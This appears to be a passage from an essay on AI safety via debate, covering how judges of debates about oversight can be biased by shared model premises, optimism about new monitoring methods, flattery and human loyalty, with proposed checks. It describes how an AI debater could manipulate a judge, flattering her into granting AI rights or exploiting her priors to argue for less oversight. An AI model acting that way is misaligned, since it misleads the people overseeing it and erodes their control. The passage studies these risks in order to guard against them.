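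Amodei also distinguished between AI governing society and AI completing a particular task from beginning to end. This distinction is useful in a debate because a safe record at driving cars is little evidence that AI can run a government. But a debater could also use it to make a decision sound less important than it is. For example, they could call dispatching ambulances a task, even though deciding whose emergency comes first when there are too few ambulances is closer to governing.

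The companies have commercial interests in this dispute, and their models may have learned the companies' positions. Two copies of one company's model could agree on a premise that a rival's model would dispute. An opponent from another company should help with this kind of bias, though not with the kind Trabelsi and colleagues found.

### Optimism about new safety methods

Irving describes a different bias, which is that "people love to be optimistic that new safety schemes might work". This optimism may be strongest among the experts who would judge debates about oversight. He notes that many organisations plan to use scalable oversight for automated safety research, and warns that a systematic bias can spoil even the ideal procedure that debate is meant to approximate. UK AISI's safety case excludes value judgements, but this bias affects the factual questions that remain.

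For example, suppose a new monitoring method passes a test that working methods pass 90% of the time and failing ones pass 30% of the time. If only one in ten new methods works, the chance that this one does is

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 25%

A judge who assumes that half of new methods work will put the chance that this one works at 75%. A debater arguing for less oversight can describe the test in detail without challenging her assumption. Its opponent can win by telling her how often earlier methods failed, if it has that information. If both debaters learned about safety research from papers that mostly report successes, they may also overestimate how often new methods work.

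### Conceding too much and refusing too much

An AI debater can lead a judge to make mistakes in AI's favour by flattering her. It might say that thoughtful people have always extended moral concern before their neighbours did, and that she is one of them. She may then grant an AI system rights to live up to that description, without asking whether the system can feel anything. A debater can also turn her against AI by appealing to her loyalties. If it asks whether she stands with the city's dispatchers or with a machine, she may reject an AI system for dispatching ambulances, even if good evidence shows that it would save lives when running unsupervised.

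Telling judges to side with humans when in doubt would make them less likely to grant AI too much authority or moral consideration, but more likely to grant it too little. Which mistake is worse depends on the question. The council can take back authority from a dispatch system if it has kept its dispatchers in practice, but probably not if it has dismissed them. Refusing a good system makes patients wait longer every day. Granting AI too much moral consideration could limit people's ability to control a dangerous system, while granting too little could mean mistreating beings that suffer.

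To check for human solidarity, developers could show some judges the same debate, but about a firm of human dispatchers with the same record as the AI system. If these judges approve the firm while the others reject the AI, loyalty to humans may explain the difference. But the judges may also have a sensible reason, for example that a court can hold a person responsible for a fatal mistake.

That test would not reveal a premise that both debaters accept. Someone outside the debate could list the claims neither side has disputed and ask the debaters to defend each one. The outsider should probably be a human rather than a model, since all 11 models in Trabelsi and colleagues' study leaned the same way. A retired dispatcher, for instance, might ask how often her colleagues overruled the system during the trial.
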